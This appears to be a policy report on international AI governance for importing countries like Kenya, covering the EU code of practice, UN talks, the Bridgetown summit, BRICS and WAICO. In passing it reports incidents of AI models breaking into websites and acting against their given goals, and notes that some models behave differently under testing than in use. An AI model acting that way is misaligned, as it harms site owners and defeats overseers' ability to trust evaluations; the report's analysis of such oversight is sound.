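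The network's members most visibly share methods. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, British, American and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, to find out why different teams get different results from the same test. This matters a great deal to governments that hope to recognise foreign results. Kenya took part in a later exercise that covered ten languages, including Kiswahili. Another exercise dealt with AI agents. Countries outside the network can also use the published methods and results.

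The network cannot require a company to submit a model, and joining it does not entitle Kenya to see what a developer has told the British institute in confidence. Joint testing is therefore easiest for open-weight models, which a middle-income country could obtain anyway. For closed models, Kenya would need the developer's permission or a separate agreement with a government that already has access.

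Members also have little power to act on what they learn. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the EU's AI Office could force a developer to respond to its findings. Kenya would gain more from the network if members agreed to add a few questions from each country to their routine tests and to tell all members when a model fails those questions. This would cost much less than a national laboratory and would not require anyone to publish company secrets.

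### Whether to build on the EU code of practice

The ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, proposes that developing countries build on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. European officials published the code in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the risks of major accidents, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers that sign it promise to assess these risks and to report serious incidents on a set schedule.

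The proposal would spare a country such as Kenya much of the work of writing and testing its own standard. A small ministry would struggle, for example, to design a "human uplift" test, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The code is one of only two texts in the twenty-jurisdiction study that call for such tests.

As with other European rules, developers might change the model itself or only the documents they give to European customers. Building on the code would be worthwhile either way, because a government could require any supplier that has signed it to hand over the risk summaries and incident reports it already gives the AI Office. The supplier would find it hard to object to the expense, though it might still object that the material is confidential.

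Opponents say this imports priorities set elsewhere. Okolo and Raji report that critics of spreading EU rules more widely point to differences in social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. The code was written for European law, and its list of severe risks omits much of what the African Union's strategy covers, such as electronic waste and the loss of local knowledge. A ministry with three AI specialists could use all their time checking European paperwork on biological weapons, leaving nobody to examine the algorithm that allocates its farm credit.

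The objection is strong against treating the code as a complete AI policy, but weaker against using it for severe risks that originate in the model. Few African governments would want less evidence on whether a chatbot can help someone attack a power grid. They could take that evidence from Europe and have their own staff work on local languages, public services and the risks in the African strategy. This division of work would fail only if ministers took a European document as proof that a model was safe for a Kenyan clinic, which the code does not test.

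A more practical weakness is that the code binds only the developers that sign it, and signing does not give them a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act. Only formal European standards can provide that presumption, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed. A Kenyan law that accepted signatories without further checks would therefore rely on their promises, and only the AI Office could punish a company for breaking the underlying European duties.

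Kenya would also have to decide what happens when the code changes. If its law refers to the code "as amended", officials in Brussels could weaken a Kenyan rule without Kenya's consent. If it fixes the 2025 text, the rule will become outdated as models improve. Parliament could instead adopt the current measures for two or three years and require a Kenyan regulator to approve each revision. The regulator would need a few people who understand the code well enough to reject a revision, but far fewer than it would need to write its own.

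## United Nations proposals for talks, a risk framework and a capacity fund

Even if Kenya approved each revision of the EU's code for itself, it would still be reacting to decisions that officials make in Brussels, whereas at the United Nations it can speak before decisions are made. In 2026 the UN held its first worldwide talks on AI governance, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a common framework for managing AI risks and a fund to help poorer countries use and test AI, neither of which exists yet.

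### How the Global Dialogue works

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific Panel in the same resolution in August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, under which governments and others "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and look for ways to make AI serve the UN's development goals. They do not negotiate a treaty. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session and wrote the summary, so governments did not have to negotiate its wording.

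According to the United Nations (2026), Guterres's office, the telecommunications agency ITU, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies share the secretariat. The last three also reviewed the candidates for the Panel and help staff it. This overlap makes it easier to pass evidence from the scientists to the diplomats, but a government that distrusts one of these agencies has to deal with it in both the Panel and the talks.

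Six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

When the UN launched both bodies in September 2025, UN News (2025) reported that the Panel would present its annual report at the Dialogue so that policy could rest on independent science. In 2026, the Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, too late to inform the written submissions and only five days before the Dialogue session opened. A ministry with two AI specialists could hardly have read the report, compared it with local experience and agreed a position in that time.

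### What the Geneva session produced

Delegates met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The chairs counted over 3,000 participants, more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. On either count, no more than 30 of the UN's 193 members did not attend.

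The chairs saw "emerging convergence" on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and above all the protection of children, throughout a system's life.
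- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Any government could accept all four points without changing what it does. The first is probably the most useful to importing countries, because their officials can cite it when a donor offers free chatbot subscriptions but no training.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The result covers all the governments that answered, including rich ones, so it is only a rough guide to the views of developing countries. It also exaggerates the disagreement, because the same project can serve both priorities. For example, a Ghanaian team hired by a ministry to test a chatbot used by patients would add to the ministry's capacity and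 help keep those patients safe.

The US delegation took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres named four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

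### Costa Rica's "minimal viable interoperability"

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister and co-lead of the session on safety, made the most specific proposal from a developing country. She wanted countries to have a common way to prove that they apply the AI principles they already have. "The world does not need more AI principles," she said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*.

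She called her plan "minimal viable interoperability". Before the Dialogue's 2027 session, governments would agree on shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, incident reports that other countries can use, and methods for testing in several languages. They would also work towards recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates. Poorer countries could introduce these measures in stages, and every country would keep its own laws.

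Shared terms matter even when two countries run the same test. Suppose testers in Lima and San José put the same 1,000 harmful requests to one chatbot, which answers 40 of them fully and 60 in part. If only the Lima testers count partial answers as failures, they will report a failure rate of 10%, while the San José testers will report 4%.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a large Indian technology company, warned that shared terms would not be enough. In an international technical standard, he said, "transparency" can mean that a company is able to explain its model's output, whereas under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Infosys had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks and found the task much harder than expected. Ahmed concluded that governments would have to compare requirements one by one.

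Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. Japan and its ASEAN partners, Singapore in particular, have compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with ASEAN's framework, and he said they found far more similarities than gaps. But Japan helped create the G7 code, and ASEAN's guides draw heavily on Singapore's frameworks. It would be a stronger test if Kenya compared its own bill with the Chinese rules.

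Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explained why poorer countries lose most when rules differ. Developers can move to places with weak oversight, victims may not know which country's law applies, and small firms cannot afford to study several sets of rules. A weak state may have to adopt a powerful one's rules even if they suit it poorly. He suggested linking national regulatory sandboxes so that regulators in two countries can supervise a trial together.

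Reactions to the session were mixed. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab called it a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are closing (*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). At a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some experts saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, but others found the talks abstract. They also pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

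### What the leaders of the safety track want next

Bogantes Zamora and her co-lead, Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, published their own proposals in September in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They argue that developers should publish their safety procedures, report incidents, and release a new system only after independent testers have checked it against agreed thresholds.

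The two authors recommend several immediate steps for the UN. The first is a formal channel for getting the Panel's evidence to the diplomats before May 2027. The annual presentation is not enough, because a delegate cannot ask the Panel a question in February and get an answer before the talks. The channel would need limits, however. If delegates could also comment on findings before publication, governments would regain some of the influence over the Panel that they gave up in 2025.

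They also want a common baseline for safety that draws on existing texts, including the OECD principles, the G7 code, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. This would save years of drafting. But rich countries wrote the OECD and G7 texts and companies made the Seoul commitments, so only the UNESCO text had the support of most developing countries from the start. A baseline built from these texts could leave out developing countries' concerns unless those countries can add to it, for example with a requirement to test in local languages.

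Finally, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to attend. Almost every UN member already keeps diplomats in New York, so for the 2027 session the fund would mainly help bring specialists from the capitals. If each trip cost $5,000, sending two specialists from each of the G77's 134 members would cost about $1.3 million, which is a small sum for ensuring that delegations understand the tests they are discussing.

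### Why the UN went to Barbados

Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He linked the increase to incidents in which AI models had broken into websites, some of them public, and acted against the goals people had given them.

A week before those speeches, a reporter asked Guterres whether the gathering could also serve as a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare one but that a serious summit would make sense "at the right moment", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He wanted governments, companies, scientists and civil society to take part, and said that the countries at the frontier should contact one another and agree on common guardrails. That same week, President Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy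 humanity a "HOAX".

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety less than ten weeks later, on 23 November. Gill gave Goldberg two reasons for choosing Barbados. The country has long argued that those most exposed to a global problem should help shape the response, and a summit there could widen a debate that usually centres on the countries that build the leading models. Prime Minister Mia Mottley was already well known for making the same argument about climate change. Barbados's small size was another advantage, though Gill did not mention it, because neither Washington nor Beijing could see the country as a rival in AI.

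The UN expected about 150 participants, in person and online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, industry leaders, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung, citing another UN notice, puts the number at more than 250. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, Noura Al Kaabi, and the Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Emmanuel Macron and Brad Smith of Microsoft sent video messages.

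Participants discussed the subject at two roundtables, one on managing risk, including model evaluations and lessons from incidents, and the other on access, languages and culture. At the second, Al Kaabi presented a model that Emirati developers had built for their own dialect of Arabic, but few middle-income governments could pay for such a model.

### What the Bridgetown Call asks for

Guterres and Mottley closed the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the South, and for shared regional pools of AI chips. Mottley said they had urged support for an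 international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

She may have been referring to a call that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched in September. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed it by the eve of the summit. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that call.

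The Bridgetown Call comes from its two hosts because the organisers had not planned a negotiated text. It is unclear which governments formally support it, and Berliner Zeitung describes it as a political appeal with no firm financial commitments. Skipping negotiation let the hosts finish in a day, but a Kenyan diplomat cannot quote the Call to an American or Chinese colleague as a text both their governments accepted.

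The best-known request concerns an AI Risk Management Framework, but reports differ on what Guterres asked member states to do. In the UN's own account, which allAfrica carried, he asked them to "begin discussions" on a framework. The French news agency AFP quoted him as asking them to develop one within the next year, with "independent and credible" oversight (translated from the Romanian text in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). Governments could satisfy the first request with a single meeting in May 2027, while the second would require a finished document by late November.

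### The six parts of the proposed framework

Guterres listed six parts. The table's second column gives examples of what each might mean for an importing country, and the third lists some choices governments still have to make.

| Part | Possible example | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Every AI agent has an off switch that its developer has tested | Whether developers must comply |
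| Common approaches to testing | Testers in Accra and London use the same scoring | Who writes the questions, and in which languages |
| Clear safeguards and standards | A hospital asks suppliers to meet a recognised standard | Which existing standards to use |
| Basic transparency requirements | Developers report serious incidents and near misses | Whom they tell, and how soon |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Outsiders examine a model before its release | Who they are, what they may see, and what follows if a model fails |
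| Support so that every country can take part | Training and computing power for a new testing team | Who pays |

Gill told Goldberg that a country that only uses foreign models could benefit because its officials would know which risks to prioritize and which measures reduce them. They would then prepare for the remaining risk, perhaps with insurance.

Caribbean governments jointly insure against hurricanes and earthquakes through a regional fund that pays out quickly when a measurement such as wind speed passes an agreed level. A similar fund for AI incidents would need an equally clear trigger. The length of an outage is easy to measure, but the harm from a stolen database may take months to appear. Insurers would also need figures on past incidents, which they cannot get while reporting is voluntary for developers.

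WAM (2026) reported that Guterres, in his opening speech, ruled out a single model for all countries and asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. These requests overlap heavily with Costa Rica's proposal in Geneva. Governments could therefore start with the documentation and the incident form, which cost little and don't require developers to change their AI models.

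### Who evaluates, with what access, and with what consequence

The fifth part, independent evaluation and oversight, is the most ambitious and the least developed. The Panel cannot carry out evaluations because the General Assembly limited it to existing research. National safety institutes could, but most of them belong to rich countries. Private testers are another option. Tanner and colleagues report broad agreement among their experts that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the institutes. But a private tester that depends on a developer's permission or fees is not fully independent of that developer.

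The United States and China are already organising AI evaluation separately. An American government centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its agreements with the first three cover testing before release. In July a Chinese government academy invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing general-purpose models. Neither government is likely to accept the other's verdict on models from its own country. Brazil or Kenya could offer to host joint tests that both might tolerate, but would first need staff whom both respect.

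Under a voluntary scheme in an American executive order of June 2026, developers can give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A UN framework could ask developers to give a recognised international team access for the same period. Developers might refuse, but they would have to explain why they trust one government and not an international team.

The number of attempts that testers can make also matters. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* each time someone tries a certain trick. The chance that *n* independent attempts reveal no failure is

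(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If criminals tried the trick 100,000 times, a model at that limit would still fail about 300 times. A tester who has a week and a cap on daily queries can rule out much less than one with a month and no cap, though both might report "no failures found". Any common format should record how many attempts the testers made and what access they had. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and some models do not.

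Guterres's list includes no penalty for a developer whose model fails a test. Gill told reporters before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something that countries could use to build their own safety systems, according to Global Issues. Each government would then decide what to do when a model fails. The European Union could fine the developer. Barbados could refuse to buy the model, or end its contract using the termination right that Mottley wants included in every sale.

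Rules can have serious consequences without a treaty behind them. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members, issues recommendations against money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls that banks and investors watch. Barbados, which is not a member, was on that list from 2020 to 2024, so its officials know how much pressure a non-binding standard set by outsiders can create. A similar body for AI would help importing countries only if it graded developers. If it graded governments on their AI controls, as the task force grades them on money laundering, most of the countries on its list would probably be poor.

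### What three billion dollars would buy

In a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries in developing countries. He set a target of $3 billion and called it less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). The comparison holds for companies with yearly revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon or Alphabet. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, the plan was called the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building and the $3 billion was a target for initial pledges. Berliner Zeitung notes that the hosts' declaration names no donors.

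The fund would hold $3 billion, far less than a large data centre costs. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors that a one-gigawatt data centre costs between $50 billion and $60 billion, including chips. The whole fund would cover 5% to 6% of that. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital in 2026, or about $3 billion every day and a half.

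The sum looks small even if none of it pays for a data centre. Divided equally among the G77's 134 members over five years, it comes to about $4.5 million a year each, less than half the average budget of a national AI safety institute. Donors would probably favour the poorest countries, and middle-income states might receive very little. These states would need to show that funding them also helps their neighbours, for instance by paying for a Kenyan laboratory that tests models in Swahili for the whole region.

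But $3 billion would achieve a lot if it were spent on people and data. If, for illustration, a carefully checked set of test questions cost $500,000 per language, covering the roughly 1,000 languages that already have the foundations for AI would cost $500 million, a sixth of the target. The Panel found in its November brief that data is the most reusable investment. Chips bought in 2027 would be badly out of date within a few years, and a fund that spent heavily on computing power would also send much of its money to NVIDIA and the cloud companies.

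### Regional pools and centres of excellence

Pooling chips reduces the number needed. For example, ten ministries that each need 100 advanced chips for one month a year could take turns using the same 100, instead of buying 1,000 that would sit idle for the other eleven months. Xinhua reports that the Bridgetown participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to fund such pools jointly, so that every country has at least a basic level of computing power.

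The members of a computing pool would have to agree whose work goes first when two of them need the machines in the same week. They would also have to choose a host country, whose courts could order access to the machines. A health ministry in Ghana might therefore hesitate to send patient records to a pool in Nigeria. The new American licence rule for advanced chips also makes Brazil and Indonesia, two obvious hosts, harder to use unless an American company owns the machines. Regional governments might end up renting their pool from Microsoft or Amazon, which could still be cheaper than renting separately but would do little for their independence.

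Training has progressed further. The UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. The number of centres alone is a poor measure of help, because a university department can join the network without adding staff. A finance ministry in Peru would want to know how many people the centres train each year, and whether any of them learn to test a frontier model.

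The network might start with incident response. According to Global Issues, Gill cited World Bank figures that rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The comparison leaves out middle-income countries, many of which have a national team but few staff who have dealt with an AI agent. Training an existing team would be quicker than founding an AI institute, and the team would also learn to deal with ordinary cyberattacks.

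### No treaty, no pledges and no commitment from Washington or Beijing

The UN's plan has no legal force, which is the most obvious objection to it. Gill said in Geneva that the usual multilateral model dates from the 1950s and that AI needs a new approach in which countries learn from one another. He has good reason to avoid a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they only extended those talks to 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung. A non-binding framework could be ready much sooner and help a country choose its suppliers. But it could not stop a developer from training a dangerous model, so it would not replace the limits that many safety researchers want.

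The fund's lack of money is a harder objection to answer. Guterres can argue that his target is small, but donors have known about it since February, and the hosts' declaration in November still named no donors. One modest pledge from India or Brazil might do more than another appeal, since it would show rich donors that the fund's likely users also value it. Without any money, the promise to help every country apply the framework would fail first, and only states that already have testers could use the rest.

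Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China. It reports that Renata Dwan and Gill recall, in an article on international AI safety, that neither country supported earlier central safety initiatives. Gill helped to organise the summit, so he has no motive to exaggerate this weakness. But their point also means that other governments have gone ahead without the two powers before, and they could do so again for shared terms, local-language tests and a common incident form.

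However, the absence of the American and Chinese governments matters more here, because companies in those countries hold the evidence that an evaluator would need. Developers may cooperate voluntarily, as several did in Paris, but they can withdraw when a result threatens sales. Meanwhile, the two governments are setting up their own AI hotline. If they use it to share warnings about serious incidents, other countries will have no right to receive them, and a hospital in Lima could learn of a dangerous AI agent only after it had reached the hospital's network.

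### A departing Secretary-General and a crowded year

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making his appeal. According to Mediafax, he said he would recommend that his successor pay particular attention to the control of AI. The successor may have other priorities and could replace Gill. But the appeal is addressed to member states, and a group of them could take it up without waiting for the new Secretary-General. The General Assembly, not Guterres, has the power to turn it into formal talks.

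Gill listed three meetings in 2027 where governments could act: the Global Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss summit on AI in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Only the Global Dialogue gives every UN member the right to attend. The G20 summit falls after a one-year deadline counted from the Bridgetown summit.

The Assembly took eight months to agree on the four-page resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. If its members started work on a framework in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, they would finish around September, two months before the deadline. If they waited until the May session to start, they would probably miss the deadline. Middle-income governments that want the framework could save time by circulating a short first draft before the New York session. The draft could focus on Costa Rica's five items and leave the question of who evaluates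 frontier models for separate talks.

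## BRICS, the New Delhi summit and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments that want a draft framework before the New York session could also work on it outside the United Nations, because fewer states would have to agree. Developing countries have led three large AI efforts outside the UN since 2025. BRICS, a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in July 2025. India hosted a world summit on AI in February 2026. In July 2026, China and 28 other states signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

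| | BRICS statement | New Delhi summit | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Eleven emerging economies | Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration | 38 founding states |
| Legal form | Political statement | Political declaration | Treaty |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Each government decides whether to endorse | Not given in China's announcement |
| Scientific function | No independent scientific body | None of its own | None in China's announcement |
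| Treatment of safety | General wording on "potential risks" | Voluntary promises and shared tools | "Safe" AI is an aim |

### The BRICS statement of July 2025

BRICS has no founding treaty and works by consensus, so any member can block a sentence in a joint text. Its leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025 and issued a separate statement on AI alongside their main declaration. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) describes the AI statement as their first joint text on AI governance.

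MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) reported that the leaders wanted global AI governance "with the United Nations at its core". The summit took place seven weeks before the General Assembly created the scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

BRICS leaders also wanted a framework based on sovereignty, development and ethical responsibility, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. Sovereignty appeals to every member, though for different reasons. Ethiopia can use it to reject rules that richer countries wrote without consulting Africans, and China can use it to keep foreign inspectors out of its AI laboratories. The principle helps BRICS agree on a statement, but it would make a binding inspection agreement harder to reach.

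The leaders called for open-source AI and worldwide sharing of knowledge (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). President Lula told the summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). China is the only BRICS member with frontier developers, so most of the sharing would have to come from Chinese companies. These companies already publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but for commercial reasons that could change. If the companies stopped, a political statement would give Brazil or Ethiopia no legal claim.

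The main declaration describes AI risks in broad terms. It says that AI governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", according to TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). That phrase could cover both a faked video in a Brazilian election and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so a minister could not use it to decide which risk to prepare for first.

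D'Auria reports that three partner countries, Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, also endorsed the AI statement. Malaysia and Cuba were later among the first states to sign the WAICO agreement.

### What BRICS added in 2026

India chaired the next BRICS summit, in New Delhi in September 2026. The leaders promised to implement the AI statement from Rio and called for wider access to AI resources, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also wanted a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". Sovereignty had been a principle for making rules in Rio, but in New Delhi it was closer to control of compute and data, which costs far more to achieve.

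The practical additions were modest. Leaders welcomed a network of start-up incubators and agreed to keep considering an innovation fund. *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026) reports that the fund "remains conceptual". Leaders also noted a proposal for a shared collection of digital public infrastructure (basic software such as payment and identity systems). A feasibility study would look at a fast communications network linking the members.

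The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders stressed the importance of yearly cyber exercises in the financial sector. They also acknowledged work on assessing the risks of new technologies from the perspective of emerging economies. The exercises may be the most useful item for safety, because a central bank that has practised its response to an intrusion is better prepared for an AI agent that breaks into a payment system. They don't require anyone to examine the model behind the agent, so South Africa or Egypt can take part without access to a frontier laboratory.

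### How India changed the summit series

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first held in a developing country. Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. There, 28 countries, including India, China, Brazil and Kenya, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France changed the name to the AI Action Summit in 2025, and India chose "Impact".

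India made safe and trusted AI one of the summit's seven themes, alongside others such as skills, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. The change gave more attention to questions that most importing governments face every day, such as how to train teachers or get enough computing power for a university, and less to the severe risks that had prompted the first summit. In September, BRICS leaders repeated the title of one theme almost exactly when they called for "leveraging AI for economic growth and social good".

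Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 61 countries for the Paris appeal a year earlier. China endorsed it, as did the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it contained only voluntary measures, including a shared collection of safety tools and tests.

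The companies' promises also changed. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. In New Delhi, leading American and Indian developers instead promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures.

Testing in more languages is close to what countries such as Kenya and Peru need most, and the Seoul summit had offered them little of it. But neither New Delhi promise would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The Seoul promises remained in place, but the New Delhi summit created no body to check whether companies had kept them. Responsibility for the summits passes to a new host each time, so governments have no permanent office to ask what happened to a promise.

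### From Li Qiang's proposal to a treaty

WAICO is meant to have such an office. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping took up the plan at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, and that by June 2026 officials said they were stepping up preparations.

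Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, just under a year after the proposal. Until then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), an article that draws on Reuters. The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much Kenya or Brazil contributed to the agreement, whereas anyone could compare the successive drafts of the General Assembly's resolution on the Panel.

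*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a regional communications body of mostly former Soviet states, adds the goal of wider access to AI technologies and services.

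"Independent" means that WAICO is not part of the United Nations. The General Assembly does not set its budget or appoint its staff, and the scientific Panel has no formal role in it. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance gave WAICO some diplomatic standing but did not create a legal tie to the UN.

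The signatories still have to ratify the agreement. China's legislature approved it in November 2026. According to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members.

Other governments may take much longer. Brazil's Congress has to approve treaties, and its lower house has already spent two years on the country's AI bill. Kenya's parliament must also consider a treaty, after public consultation. In early November, China's planning agency was still working to get the organisation running.

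### Votes and money

The foreign ministry's announcement covers WAICO's legal status, aims and seat, but not its organs, voting rules or funding. Those arrangements will determine how much influence a country such as Zambia has.

If every member had one vote and decisions needed a simple majority, China would need 19 of the other 37 members on its side. Many international organisations work this way. But the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in 2013, gives larger shareholders more votes. China holds about 26% of the votes, and the bank's most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them alone.

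Equal votes would not settle the matter, because staff and programmes depend on money. China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while all the other known signatories of the WAICO agreement together pay about 6%. If WAICO divided its costs in the same proportions, China's share would be

20 / (20 + 6) ≈ 77%.

If members contributed according to their ability to pay, the organisation would therefore depend on one government. The UN limits this problem by capping the largest contributor's share at 22%. With a cap that low, WAICO would have to either shrink its budget or ask Indonesia, Brazil and Russia for much more.

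The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which then publishes them. So outsiders should be able to read the WAICO agreement's rules once it enters into force. A parliament deciding whether to ratify the agreement needs to read them before then.

### Who signed

The ministry's account names six of the first 29 signatories: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Supercar Blondie, a website best known for cars, gives a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. It is a weak source, but its list has ten African and twelve Asian states, which matches the regional counts that Stan takes from Reuters.

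Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which repeats an official notice. That brings the identified signatories to 37, one fewer than the Chinese government's total. The table sorts them by World Bank income group, with the later eight in italics.

| Income group | Signatories |
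|---|---|
| High | *Brunei*, Oman, Russia |
| Middle: Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Kenya, Lesotho, Senegal, South Africa, *Tanzania*, *Togo*, Zambia |
| Middle: Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, *Iran*, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, *Viet Nam* |
| Middle: Europe and the Americas | Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, *Dominica*, *Georgia*, Nicaragua, Serbia |
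| Low or unclassified | Ethiopia, Mozambique, *Sudan*, Venezuela |

Thirty of WAICO's 37 members are middle-income countries, or 29 if the "Congo" on its list is the Democratic Republic of the Congo rather than the Republic of the Congo. By contrast, nearly all of the first nine governments to sign the Paris Call were from rich countries, and none of the nine has joined WAICO.

But most middle-income countries have not joined. India, Nigeria, Mexico, Bangladesh and the Philippines are on neither list. WAICO has 38 members, less than a quarter of the 163 delegations that the chairs counted at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva that month.

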